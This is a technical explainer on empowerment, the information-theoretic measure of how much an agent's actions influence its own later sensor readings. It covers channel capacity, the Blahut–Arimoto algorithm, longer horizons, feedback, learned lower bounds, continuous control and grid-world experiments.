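# Empowerment as an intrinsic objective, and what happens when several agents each maximise their own

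## What is empowerment, and why describe an agent's actions as a channel?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later senses. In this literature, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a character in a simulated world. Researchers mostly use empowerment as an intrinsic objective, a goal that follows from the agent's own build and situation and needs no external reward. An agent with this objective seeks situations where it could bring about many different results and tell them apart, but it doesn't value any one result over another.

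Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, then at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in 2005. Most of what is distinctive about it comes from treating the agent's actions as messages and the world as a noisy channel that carries them. This mainly adds precision when there is only one agent, but it is more useful when there are several, because each agent's activity becomes noise in the others' channels.

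### From a loop to a channel

An agent and its world form a loop. The agent reads its sensor and acts, the action changes the world, and the changed world produces the next reading. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* (2005) describes this loop with three variables for the sensor, the action, and the state of everything else. It then considers only the part of the loop from an action to a later reading. Each action gives each possible reading some probability, and the full table of these probabilities is called a channel in information theory.

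Claude Shannon developed information theory in 1948 for communication, where a sender puts a signal into a channel and a receiver gets a possibly garbled signal out. In empowerment, the agent is both sender and receiver. It sends signals through the world by acting with its limbs or motors, and receives them with its eyes or instruments, so the world is the channel.

A channel captures two facts that the simpler method of counting the agent's available actions would miss: different actions can have the same result, and the same action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and his co-authors raised both as problems with counting. Reducing the table to one number takes three definitions.

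### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it. For a variable X with probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, since its result is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable tells about another:

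I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The second term is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Suppose a person tosses a fair coin and an assistant calls out heads or tails. If the assistant always calls it correctly, the call carries 1 bit about the coin. If the assistant calls heads or tails at random, the call carries 0 bits about the coin, even though the calls vary.

Now give the coin to an agent that can lay it heads up or tails up and then look at it. If the agent does each half the time, its action and the face it sees share 1 bit. If it lays the coin heads up nine times in ten, they share only 0.47 bits, although its grip on the coin is exactly as good as before. Mutual information therefore mixes two things, what the channel permits and what the sender happens to do with it. Channel capacity strips out the second by taking the best case over all the ways of choosing inputs:

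C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

The capacity for this coin is 1 bit. It stays at 1 bit if the agent gains a third action, tossing the coin, because the best input distribution gives tossing zero probability. An agent that chose the three actions with equal probability would get only two thirds of a bit, because chance would determine the face a third of the time.

The channel must measure what the agent's actions cause. A man who opens his umbrella whenever it rains creates a strong correlation between umbrella and rain but has no influence on the weather. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey chapter that is still the best single introduction, therefore builds the channel from interventions. The channel's probabilities describe what would follow if the agent chose its action without regard to what it had just seen. Under this definition, opening the umbrella gives the man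 zero empowerment over the weather.

### The definition

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own later sensor readings, starting from a given state of the world. In symbols,

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S' | s).

Here s is the starting state, A is the action, and S' is the later sensor reading. A can also stand for a sequence of actions, with the agent reading its sensor at the end. The number of steps in the sequence is the horizon. With five possible actions and a horizon of three, there are 125 sequences. The usual calculation treats each sequence as a single action that the agent would choose in advance and carry out without reading its sensor along the way. For small finite channels, standard algorithms find the maximum.

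In a deterministic world, no algorithm is needed to calculate empowerment. Each action leads to exactly one reading, so H(S'|A) is zero and the agent only has to maximise H(S'). This entropy is greatest when all the reachable readings are equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings the agent can reach. Four reachable readings give 2 bits, and eight give 3.

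Empowerment depends on the number of different results, not the number of actions. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the other founding paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv imagine an agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same perceived result. This agent has no control, and its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If an agent instead has ten buttons, nine that ring a bell and one that lights a lamp, its empowerment is 1 bit, which it attains by pressing the lamp button half the time.

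Noise lowers the figure, and does so faster than one might guess. Take an agent with two actions, "on" and "off", and a lamp that does the opposite of what the agent chose a quarter of the time. Whichever action the agent takes, the uncertainty about the lamp is that of the bent coin, h(0.25) = 0.81 bits, where h stands for the entropy of a two-way outcome. The lamp's own entropy can be at most 1 bit, which it reaches when the agent picks each action half the time. So the capacity is

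1 − h(0.25) = 0.19 bits.

The lamp does what the agent chose three times in four, but the agent has less than a fifth of the empowerment it would have with a working switch. With errors one time in ten, it would have 0.53 bits. With errors half the time, it would have none, since the lamp would no longer depend on the switch. If the lamp always did the opposite of what the agent chose, the agent would have a full bit again, because its choice would still determine the lamp's state.

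The capacities of independent channels add, so five of the unreliable lamps, each with its own switch and each separately visible, have a combined capacity of 0.94 bits. An empowerment maximiser would therefore prefer one reliable lamp, with a capacity of 1 bit, to five unreliable ones, but would prefer six unreliable lamps to the reliable one.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes in a deterministic environment, but in general, like any capacity, it describes many repeated uses of the channel. An agent with 0.19 bits could send itself one reliable yes-or-no message for every five or six uses of the lamp, but only as an average over very long strings of messages. On a single try, it has a 75% chance of getting the outcome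 it chose.

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the definition with light controls. A dimmer dial is more empowering than a two-way switch because it gives predictable control over more levels of brightness. A dial that set a random brightness at each turn, like a wheel of fortune, would be less empowering than the switch, even though it produces more varied outcomes. A dial with eight distinct levels has an empowerment of 3 bits, the switch has 1, and the wheel of fortune has 0. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) matches variety and control to the two terms of the formula. Variety of outcomes is the H(S') term, and controllability is the H(S'|A) term, which the formula subtracts.

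The calculation doesn't depend on what causes the noise. Bad wiring could flip the lamp a quarter of the time, or a second person could do so with their own switch.

### What an agent could do, and what it can see

Empowerment measures potential influence, because the maximum in the formula ranges over everything the agent might do, whether or not it does any of it. Salge and his co-authors open by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say it is better to own one, even when they have no bottle to open. Similarly, a miser and a spendthrift with the same bank balance have the same empowerment until the spendthrift starts spending the money.

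*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), a longer paper from the original group, suggests imagining the agent with its controller removed, which leaves an "empty shell" of the body in its surroundings. Empowerment is a property of this shell. In the current terms used by the research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is a property of the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, not of the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions).

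The p(a) in the formula is a probing distribution, a hypothetical way of acting used to measure how much the channel could carry. (*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls it a "probing policy".) The 2005 papers correctly described it as the distribution an agent should follow to put the most information into its sensor, but an empowerment-seeking agent only uses it to score the states it might move to, and then moves to a good one. Someone choosing between a room with eight working switches and a room with one would walk into the first room, but would have no reason to start flicking switches at random. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls the capacity "potential" empowerment and the bits that a particular way of behaving actually transmits "effective" empowerment. Without a qualifier, "empowerment" means potential empowerment.

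Empowerment also depends on sensing, because an agent's influence counts only if it affects what the agent's own sensor detects. Klyubin and his co-authors give the example of a neurosurgeon who can see that a patient is able to make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect of the firing, directly or indirectly, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even though the surgeon can observe it. In their other example, turning a page with the left hand counts as a different action from turning it with the right only if the sensor detects more than which page is showing, such as the feel of the moving hand.

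An agent's empowerment depends on what counts as its sensor, which a designer chooses for artificial agents. Ji and colleagues ran agents in Crafter, a Minecraft-style survival game, and counted only the agent's inventory as the sensor. If they had included health and hunger, an agent would have scored higher for being able to make itself ill. The restriction applied only to scoring, so the agent could still see its health when deciding what to do.

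An agent that computes its own empowerment relies on its beliefs about what its actions do, and these can be wrong. *Active Inference* (2026) separates "objective" empowerment, which uses the environment's true probabilities, from "subjective" empowerment, which uses the agent's model of those probabilities. A gambler who wrongly believes he can influence the dice has more subjective empowerment than objective empowerment. In most simulations, the programmer gives the agent the true probabilities, so the two are equal.

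### Why anyone would want this quantity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv objected that designers write utility functions, the scores that determine which situations an adaptive system prefers, case by case and tune them by hand. Homeostasis, the regulation of variables such as body temperature and blood sugar, partly solves this problem in nature, but evolution had to find the right variables separately for each kind of organism. The three researchers wanted an alternative less specific than either.

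The idea of empowerment came from noticing that many things creatures seek give them more options. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and so reach more places. Rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more things to do. Players of the board game Othello similarly found that mobility, the number of moves open to a player, was a strong guide to who was winning. Empowerment generalises mobility to worlds with noise and imperfect senses, and has been summarised as the advice "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

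They claimed three advantages for it. It is local, since computing it takes only the dynamics within a limited horizon of the present state and no knowledge of the whole world. It is universal, because the same formula applies to a bacterium and a robot, and still applies if the robot grows another arm. And it does not depend on any task. I would discount the second a little -

 the formula is the same everywhere, but somebody still has to choose the sensor and the horizon, and Salge and colleagues acknowledge that such choices can change the result.

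The biological argument is about scarce feedback. Evolution teaches mainly through death and reproduction, populations are small next to the number of possible behaviours, and one wrong move can be fatal. An organism with a built-in, general-purpose sense of which situations are promising would have guidance long before selection had shaped a specific drive for each of them. Salge and colleagues sort the resulting claims into three hypotheses:

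- The behavioural hypothesis is that evolution has produced organisms that, in the absence of specific goals, behave *as if* they were maximising empowerment. They need not compute it. Since a dead agent has no influence on anything it can sense, an aversion to death comes with the package.
- The evolutionary hypothesis is that adaptation tends to raise an organism's empowerment, by fitting its senses and its limbs to each other. Eyes are useless in permanent darkness and costly to keep, so they should go, unless the animal can also produce a flash that they can see.
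- The AI hypothesis is that empowerment yields behaviour that helps with a wide range of goals. It has an obvious exception: if the state that a designer wants the agent to reach has low empowerment, the agent will not go there.

All three remain hypotheses. Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the work done by then did not conclusively support any of them, and the 2008 paper calls empowerment only a "hypothetical candidate" for a principle behind the evolution of senses and movement.

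Later evidence comes largely from people and bears mostly on the first hypothesis. Yiu and colleagues showed 80 children and 120 adults three machines that made stars. One made stars of the same size whichever slot the user chose, one made stars whose size matched the slot, and one made stars of random sizes. With three slots, the matching machine gives the user log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment, and the other two give none. When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the matching one. When asked which they would keep to play with, 59% of adults still chose it, but the children split about evenly among the three.

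Studies in larger and freer settings found similar evidence. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studied 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine four starting elements to make up to 720 objects. Players favoured objects that opened up further combinations. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) had 26 children and 24 adults play Crafter for up to 20 minutes with no stated aim. In both groups, players with higher empowerment also got further in the game. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers computed empowerment from the transitions each player had experienced and summed it over all states, so a player who explored more for any reason would tend to have higher measured empowerment.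 None of these studies tests the larger claim that natural selection favours empowerment.

### Curiosity, and a term from game theory

Empowerment differs from curiosity and novelty rewards, which an agent receives for learning something or encountering something unfamiliar. A television showing random static can hold a novelty-seeking agent's attention indefinitely, but it offers no empowerment because the agent's actions don't affect the static. A control panel offers as much empowerment on the thousandth day as on the first, however familiar it becomes. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with a display whose digits the agent can control. At startup, the agent must choose whether to keep the display or give it up permanently to find out whether an alarm will ever ring. An empowerment maximiser keeps the display.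 It will still notice if the alarm rings, but it can't conclude from any finite period of silence that the alarm never will. Agents that seek rare or surprising observations also keep the display, but because its output is varied and partly random.

When several agents each pursue their own empowerment, the best choice for one can depend on what the others do. The standard way to analyse such a situation is to look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each agent, such that no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. It is named after the mathematician John Nash, who set out the general theory in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951).

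## How is empowerment calculated, and how does an agent act on it?

An empowerment maximiser scores each state it might move to by maximising over hypothetical ways of acting. It then maximises again, over the moves available now, to choose an action that leads to a high-scoring state.

Confusing potential empowerment with effective empowerment gives the wrong behaviour. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hiker on a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. A hiker who wants high potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there, while one who wants high effective empowerment walks down a different trail each time.

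### From scores to actions

Suppose the agent already has a score E(s') for every state s' it could reach next. The usual rule is greedy. The agent takes the action with the highest expected score one step ahead:

a* = argmax over a of Σ p(s'|s,a) E(s'),

where p(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s'. In a deterministic world, this means moving to the best-scoring neighbour. In a continuous world the agent follows the gradient of empowerment, or tries out a handful of candidate pushes in its model and picks the best.

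Suppose going left always leads to a state with 2 bits of empowerment, while going right leads to a state with 3 bits three times in four and otherwise to a dead end with none. The expected empowerment is 2 bits for left and 2.25 bits for right, so the agent goes right, and a quarter of the time it ends up unable to affect anything.

This rule averages empowerment over the possible next states, which is only right if the agent will recognise which state it has reached. Salge and colleagues point out that this average differs from the empowerment of the averaged dynamics. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. Both rooms have a lamp and a switch, but one switch is wired in reverse. Each room has an empowerment of 1 bit, so the action's value under the rule is also 1 bit. But if the rooms look identical, the agent can't choose whether the lamp comes on, and the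 channel averaged over the two rooms has a capacity of zero.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can also get stuck at a local maximum, even when states with much higher empowerment lie beyond a few with lower empowerment. An alternative is to treat empowerment as a reward and use reinforcement learning to maximise its discounted sum over time, E(s₀) + γE(s₁) + γ²E(s₂) + …, with γ a little below 1. Ji and colleagues define the empowerment-seeking policy this way. Such an agent will pass through low-empowerment states to reach high-empowerment ones, but it has to learn or plan over a much larger part of the state space. Simulations with known dynamics mostly use the greedy one-step rule.

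### Blahut–Arimoto: scoring a state when results are noisy

Without noise, the agent calculates empowerment by counting the distinguishable results its actions can produce. With noise, it has to find the probability distribution over actions that maximises the mutual information between those actions and their results. The standard tool for this is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972.

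It starts by giving every action the same probability. For each action a, it then calculates

d(a) = Σ p(s'|a) log₂ [p(s'|a) / p(s')],

where the sum runs over the possible readings and p(s') is the overall probability of a reading under the current mix of actions. This number is large when the results of an action stand out from the mix. The update multiplies each probability accordingly and rescales the lot so that they sum to one:

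new p(a) = p(a) 2^d(a) / Σ p(b) 2^d(b),

with the lower sum running over all actions b. (Many texts, including Salge and colleagues, write exp in place of the power of 2, which requires natural logarithms in d.) The algorithm repeats both steps until the answer settles.

Take a lamp with a loose connection. "Off" always leaves it dark, and "on" lights it only half the time. If the agent picks each action half the time, the lamp is lit on a quarter of occasions, so

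d(off) = log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415, and

d(on) = ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208.

The multipliers are 2^0.415 = 1.333 and 2^0.208 = 1.155. After rescaling, the probability of "on" falls from 0.5 to 0.464. Further updates give:

| Updates made | Probability of "on" | d(off) | d(on) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
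| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The capacity always lies between the mutual information in the last column and the larger of the two d values, so a programmer can stop when the gap between them is small enough. In the limit the gap closes, and the probing distribution uses "on" 40% of the time, less often than "off", because the result of "on" is less reliable.

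The gain over equal probabilities is only about 3% here, but it is much larger when many actions have the same effect. The agent with nine bell buttons and one lamp button would score 0.47 bits if it pressed all ten equally often, against a capacity of 1 bit. Because the update only multiplies probabilities, an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

### Longer horizons

One step is often too short to tell situations apart. An agent in a tiny cell, with walls just beyond the neighbouring squares, has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field. The usual remedy is to calculate empowerment over a longer horizon of n steps, which is called n-step empowerment.

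On an open grid, an agent that can move in four directions or stay put can reach 5 squares in one step, 61 in five steps and 221 in ten. Its empowerment over these horizons is 2.3, 5.9 and 7.8 bits. The number of action sequences grows much faster, from 5 to 3,125 to almost ten million. In a deterministic grid, most of these sequences are redundant because many routes end on the same square, but in a noisy world the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm must assign a probability to every sequence.

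Salge and colleagues describe a method, which Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv called "impoverished" empowerment, that approximates a long horizon with much less computation. The agent examines all the short action sequences, keeps the few that contribute most to its empowerment, and extends only those. The method can miss opportunities that a discarded sequence would have led to.

Empowerment over a long horizon can't be calculated by adding up empowerment over shorter ones, because actions can matter jointly even when none matters alone. For example, suppose a covered box contains a toggle that starts down. At each of two steps, the agent either presses a button, which flips the toggle, or does nothing. After the second step, a lamp on the box lights up if the toggle is up. The lamp therefore lights if the agent pressed exactly once, which is the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or").

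With a horizon of one step, the agent's empowerment is zero, because the lamp stays dark whatever the agent does. With a horizon of two steps, an agent that controls both can choose whether the lamp ends up dark or lit, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Neither action alone carries any information about the final reading. If a hidden coin toss decides whether one of the presses happens, the lamp lights half the time whatever the agent does on the other step. The agent's empowerment would therefore also be zero if a stranger controlled one of the presses and made it at random, unseen by the agent.

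### What feedback adds

These calculations are open-loop, meaning the agent commits to each sequence in advance. This is convenient because the single-step algorithm then works unchanged. In 2013 Salge and colleagues guessed that allowing feedback would make little difference in most scenarios but require much more computation.

In the box example, observing before acting does make a difference. Suppose the wind presses the button at random in the first step and the agent controls only the second press. If the agent must commit in advance, its empowerment is zero. If someone takes the cover off, the agent can look at the toggle and press only when it needs to. It now chooses between two rules, "make it light" and "keep it dark", rather than between pressing and not pressing. Because it can bring about either result reliably, its empowerment returns to one bit.

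Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, built a version of empowerment on such rules. In place of a distribution over fixed sequences, they maximise over feedback policies, one for each step, which may depend on everything the agent has sensed and done since the starting state. Process empowerment is the greatest mutual information that these policies can produce between the final reading and the whole history of actions and readings that led up to it:

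E_process(s) = max I(final reading; earlier readings and actions | s).

An extension of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum. It goes through the steps of the horizon, updates the policy for each step given the policies for the others, and repeats. In a deterministic world the maximum equals ordinary empowerment, because an agent that knows its starting point and its actions learns nothing more from its observations.

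Their main example is a windy bridge. An agent on a grid starts at one end of a narrow bridge with water on both sides, and the far end opens onto an area with many more places to go. The wind sometimes moves the agent to a random neighbouring square, and an agent that falls in the water can't get out. Open-loop empowerment dips halfway across the bridge because a fixed sequence of actions can't correct for a gust, so many sequences end in the water. An agent that greedily maximises it therefore never starts to cross. Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge because the policies it covers include stepping back from the edge after a gust.

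In a second test, a preset rule pushed the agent down a hallway and into a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. The agent sometimes followed this rule and sometimes followed its empowerment gradient. Without noise, both kinds of empowerment steered it round the obstacle. When a fifth of its moves were random, only process empowerment did. Tiomkin and colleagues designed these worlds to bring out the difference between the two kinds, so the results show that feedback can matter a great deal, but not how often it does.

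As its inventors acknowledge, this definition lets chance events that the agent merely watched raise the agent's score, because the earlier readings count as part of the channel's input. If the agent's button in the uncovered box is disconnected, the wind still sets the toggle, the agent sees it, and the lamp then agrees with what the agent saw. The final reading shares 1 bit with the history, so process empowerment is 1 bit even though the agent has no control, the same score as when the button worked and gave it full control.

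Tiomkin and colleagues expect reactive policies to be necessary in worlds with several agents, since agents respond to each other, but a score of this kind could credit one agent with another's moves. A purer version would count only what the actions contribute, but Tiomkin and colleagues don't yet have an equally convenient algorithm for it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues base their closed-loop measure on directed information, a quantity from communication theory that measures the flow of information from actions to readings step by step, taking the earlier readings as given. This measure gives the disconnected button a value of zero.

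### Learning a lower bound

All of this assumes that the agent knows the channel's probabilities. A robot with a camera doesn't know them and couldn't store them all. Instead, it can train a model to infer which action was taken from the situation before and after it. If the model is accurate, the actions must have had distinguishable results.

To turn this into a number of bits, start from the fact that mutual information is symmetric. Write π(a|s) for the distribution the agent uses to choose actions, p(a|s,s') for the true probability that the action was a given the states before and after, and 𝔼 for an average over actions and their results. Then

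I(A;S'|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S',s) = 𝔼[log p(a|s,s') − log π(a|s)].

The agent knows π but not p. Put the model's guess q(a|s,s') in place of p, and add back the difference:

I(A;S'|s) = 𝔼[log q(a|s,s') − log π(a|s)] + 𝔼[log p(a|s,s') − log q(a|s,s')].

The last term is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is never negative. Dropping it leaves a lower bound:

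𝔼[log q(a|s,s') − log π(a|s)] ≤ I(A;S'|s) ≤ E(s).

The left gap closes when the model's probabilities match the true ones, and the right gap closes when π is the probing distribution that attains the capacity. For the lamp with the loose connection, suppose the agent picks "on" and "off" equally often. A crude model that assigns probability 1 to "on" when the lamp is lit, and one half to each action when it is dark, gives a bound of 0.25 bits. A perfect model assigns "off" a probability of two thirds when the lamp is dark, which raises the bound to 0.311 bits. The remaining gap to the capacity of 0.322 bits comes from the agent picking the two actions equally often.

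An agent can use log q − log π as a reward after each action and raise the bound by ordinary reinforcement learning while the model also improves. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* argues that guessing actions is more practical than predicting results because an environment usually has far fewer possible actions than possible next states.

David Barber and Felix Agakov set out the general bound in 2004. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende applied it to empowerment in 2015, training a neural network to infer open-loop action sequences from their outcomes. A year later, *Variational Intrinsic Control*, by Karol Gregor, Rezende and Daan Wierstra, replaced the sequences with options, which are closed-loop ways of behaving. The network was now trained to infer from the final state which option the agent had followed. Most later work on learning such behaviours, now usually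 called skills, used the same kind of bound, according to *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026).

Skill learning by itself trains an agent to transmit as many bits as possible from wherever it starts, but gives it no reason to move to states where it could transmit more. *Scaling Empowered Agents*, the work with the Crafter agents, adds a second policy that does this. Ji and colleagues label each skill with a vector and train a classifier to identify which skill the agent was following from two states separated by a random delay. The classifier learns by contrast, scoring the true skill against a batch of wrong ones. The average result over a sample of skills is a lower bound on the empowerment of the starting state, and the second policy receives it as a reward. In each episode, the second policy first takes the agent to a promising state, and then one of the skills runs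 from there, which supplies data for improving the estimate.

Similar contrastive estimators work for agents built on language models. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) compares one with a direct calculation that counts how often each action led from one state to another. Both methods give effective empowerment, not potential empowerment.

That limitation affects many learned estimates. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) object that earlier methods describe the agent's current policy, which can be a very weak bound on what is achievable. The bound may be weaker in some states than in others, which is a problem for an agent choosing where to go, because a low score can mean either that a state offers few options or that the agent hasn't practised there.

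Their own method estimates the maximum using only stored experience. It learns which future states each of a fixed set of skills would lead to, adjusts the skills to make those futures easier to tell apart, and then calculates the mutual information. Garg and colleagues also ran into a problem with deterministic movement through continuous space. The mutual information is at its maximum as long as no two skills pass through exactly the same point, even if their paths are very close together, so every state looks equally good. They fixed this by adding a constant amount of noise to the actions.

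### Continuous actions and infinite capacity

Any agent that can set a dial to any real number and read the result back perfectly has infinite capacity, because each doubling of precision adds a bit and the precision has no limit. Sensor noise makes the capacity finite only if the agent's actions are also limited. Otherwise, the agent could space its settings far enough apart to distinguish them despite the noise.

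With both limits in place, the capacity is finite and has a simple form. Let the reading be the action plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of variance N, and let the power budget P be the largest average squared size of the actions that the agent may consider. Then

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N).

With N = 1, a power limit of P = 3 gives 1 bit, P = 15 gives 2 bits and P = 63 gives 3 bits. Each further bit requires roughly four times the power. The capacity becomes infinite again as N goes to zero or P goes to infinity.

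Rounding continuous values into discrete bins produces artefacts. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and its position is rounded to the nearest whole number. It can reach two bins from 1.5 but only one from 1.0, so it appears to have more influence at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere.

Real bodies have several joints and several sensors, and their motion is rarely linear. The standard method for such systems replaces the problem with a linear one that has an exact answer. As *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* sets it out for a single agent, the calculation for a given state goes like this:

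1. Let the system run from that state with no control at all, and record the trajectory.
2. Work out how much a small push at each moment would change the sensor reading at the horizon. These sensitivities form a matrix, F.
3. Add Gaussian sensor noise, and assume that the hypothetical pushes are Gaussian too.
4. Divide the power budget over the possible pushes so that capacity is greatest.

A pendulum illustrates the second step. Suppose a metre-long pendulum gets a small kick of 0.1 radians per second. If it was balanced upright, the kick grows as the pendulum topples, and half a second later the angle has changed by 0.073 radians. If it was hanging straight down, gravity opposes the kick, and the angle changes by only 0.032 radians in the same time. The same kick has more than twice the effect when the pendulum is upright, so the upright position scores higher.

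For the last step, a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits F into independent directions. Each direction is a pattern of pushes that moves the sensor in a pattern of its own, and has a gain g, the square of the movement per unit of push, divided by the noise variance. (The formulas in Salge and colleagues, and in the 2024 paper discussed below, show the movement per unit itself and not its square, but power is a squared quantity, so the gain has to be one too.) The capacity is

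C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ), where the powers Pᵢ add up to P.

The solution is water-filling, which divides the power budget among the directions the way water settles in a tank with an uneven floor. The floor's height under each direction is 1/g, the amount of water is the budget, and the depth of water above each part of the floor is the power for that direction.

Suppose there are two directions, with gains of 4 and 1. The floor heights are 0.25 and 1, so the first 0.75 units of power all go to the stronger direction. With a budget of 0.5, the weaker one gets nothing and the capacity is ½ log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits. With a budget of 3, the water covers both parts and settles at a level of (3 + 0.25 + 1)/2 = 2.125. The stronger direction gets 1.875 and the weaker 1.125, for a total of

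½ log₂ 8.5 + ½ log₂ 2.125 = 2.09 bits.

An even split would give 2.06 bits, and spending everything on the stronger direction 1.85.

The budget can change which state has the highest empowerment. Another state, with a single direction of gain 5, has higher empowerment than this one at a budget of 0.5 (0.90 bits against 0.79) but lower empowerment at a budget of 3 (2.00 bits against 2.09). Salge and colleagues found such reversals in a simulated pendulum, where an agent with a large enough budget stayed at the bottom instead of swinging up. The choice of budget therefore partly determines the agent's behaviour, even when the designer chooses it for convenience.

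Earlier versions of the linear method were only accurate over short times. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, extended it to long horizons by following the uncontrolled trajectory as it curves and linearising only the small deviations from it. They checked that the result converges as the time steps shrink, so that it describes continuous time. They also generalised empowerment by letting the agent act for one period, wait, and then observe for another. Different choices of the three durations give different known measures. If the agent acts only briefly at the start and observes the very distant future, the result depends on the system's Lyapunov exponents, restricted to the directions in which the agent can push. These exponents measure how fast neighbouring trajectories separate, so empowerment is high where small actions have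 growing effects.

They then ran the whole procedure on a one-kilogram pendulum that started at the bottom. The motor could exert at most 1 newton-metre of torque, about a tenth of what it would take to hold the pendulum out horizontally, so the agent couldn't lift it directly. At each moment the agent calculated the empowerment of the states it could reach next, with a horizon of half a second, and chose the torque that led to the one with the highest empowerment. The pendulum swung back and forth in growing arcs, reached the top after about 13 seconds and stayed there, although the agent had not been given upright as a goal.

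The method has limitations besides the choice of budget. A linear approximation smooths over abrupt changes, such as when a box comes within reach and the agent can suddenly move it. The method also caps average power, whereas real motors have a hard limit on each push. And Tiomkin and colleagues doubt that the greedy rule could control anything as complex as a humanoid robot. But the calculation is fast, and it extends naturally to several agents, which can take turns water-filling against the noise the others create.

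## What does a lone empowerment maximiser do, and where does the objective go wrong?

Researchers have mostly tested empowerment maximisers in worlds small enough to map completely. In the first of these tests, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put an agent in a maze of 10 by 10 squares. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. Its sensor reads only the agent's location. Because the maze is deterministic, the agent's empowerment over five steps is the logarithm of the number of different squares where its 3,125 possible action sequences end.

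In the maze map that Salge and colleagues reproduce in their survey, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, or 11 reachable squares, to 5.52 bits, or 46. On open ground, the agent could reach 61 squares. A greedy maximiser stops permanently at the first local maximum it reaches, because an agent in a maze can stay where it is by doing nothing.

High-scoring squares also tend to be central, with a short average distance to every other square, even though the calculation covers only five steps ahead. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv found a similar correlation in random networks and in a world with a box to push. Where the correlation holds, an agent that knows only its immediate surroundings can still find a good position in the world as a whole. But nobody has worked out in general when it holds, and it fails when something important lies just beyond the horizon. For example, an agent that looks five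 steps ahead has no reason to approach a box six squares away.

### Four versions of a box

Klyubin and his co-authors also put a box in the middle of an open grid. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor reported where the box was. They used a horizon of five steps, but two steps are enough to show the pattern and allow a count by hand. On open ground, an agent can reach 13 squares in two steps, for 3.70 bits. Standing right beside the box, it gets these scores:

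| | Box that won't move | Box the agent can push |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reports the agent's location | 11 readings, 3.46 bits | 13 readings, 3.70 bits |
| Sensor reports both locations | 11 readings, 3.46 bits | 16 readings, 4.00 bits |

A box that won't move puts two squares out of the agent's reach, the one under the box and the one behind it. Seeing the box makes no difference, because the agent can't move it. A pushable box that the agent can't see has no effect on empowerment, which is the same at every square on the grid. If the agent can see the pushable box, it can end on the same square with the box in different places, and these count as different results. For example, it can push the box one square and step back to where it started.

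So the agent keeps away from the immovable box, ignores the pushable box it can't see, and walks up to the pushable box it can see. The two worlds with a pushable box are physically identical, so the agent can make the same changes in both. Only its sensor differs, and that is enough to change which squares it prefers.

### Staircases and a bridge

A designer can use this effect on purpose. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes a three-dimensional world of earth blocks, loosely modelled on Minecraft, where agents could pick up, place and destroy blocks. The sensor used for scoring covered only the agent's location, so blocks affected the score only if they helped or hindered movement.

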